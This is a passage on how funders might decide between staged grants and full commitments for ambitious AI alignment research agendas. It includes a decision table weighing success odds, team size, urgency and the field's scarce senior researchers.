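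Other commenters doubted that money was the obstacle. One guessed that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate the most unusual proposals, and that most of those people had strong opinions and their own research to do. Another thought that trying to be ambitious often makes research worse, because people stop following interesting leads they don't yet know how to scale.

The disagreement is mostly about what researchers would otherwise be doing. An ambitious agenda that employs five people and fails takes little research time from the field, but one that employs 80 of the most experienced researchers might keep them from pursuing several better agendas. A funder who wants more ambition can therefore give small, long-term grants freely, but should ask for more evidence as an agenda begins to employ a large share of the field's skilled researchers.

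### A short decision guide

| What to find out | Favours staging | Favours commitment |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is success before any test? | Too unlikely to justify the full sum | So likely that a failed test would not change the decision |
| How small a team could test the central idea? | A few people | Most of the full team |
| How soon would good and bad work look different? | Within months | After several years |
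| What would a year's delay do? | Little harm, or the work would be too late anyway | Make work that could have been in time too late |
| Who has already tested the team? | Nobody outside it | Independent funders or colleagues, over several years |
| What would the money buy? | Computing and other things that are easy to cut | Salaries for people who must give up secure jobs |
| Who else would the agenda need? | Many of the field's scarce senior researchers | People who would not otherwise work on alignment |
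| How much would another review cost? | Little compared with the next grant | Nearly as much as the next grant |

The answers can differ for different parts of the same grant. A funder might promise a proven team five years of salaries but pay for only one year of computing, releasing the rest of the computing money once an outside group confirms that it is producing sound research. If the rows still conflict, the funder should usually decide based on the starting chance of success, because neither urgency nor a shortage of grantmakers justifies paying the full price for an agenda that is too unlikely to succeed.
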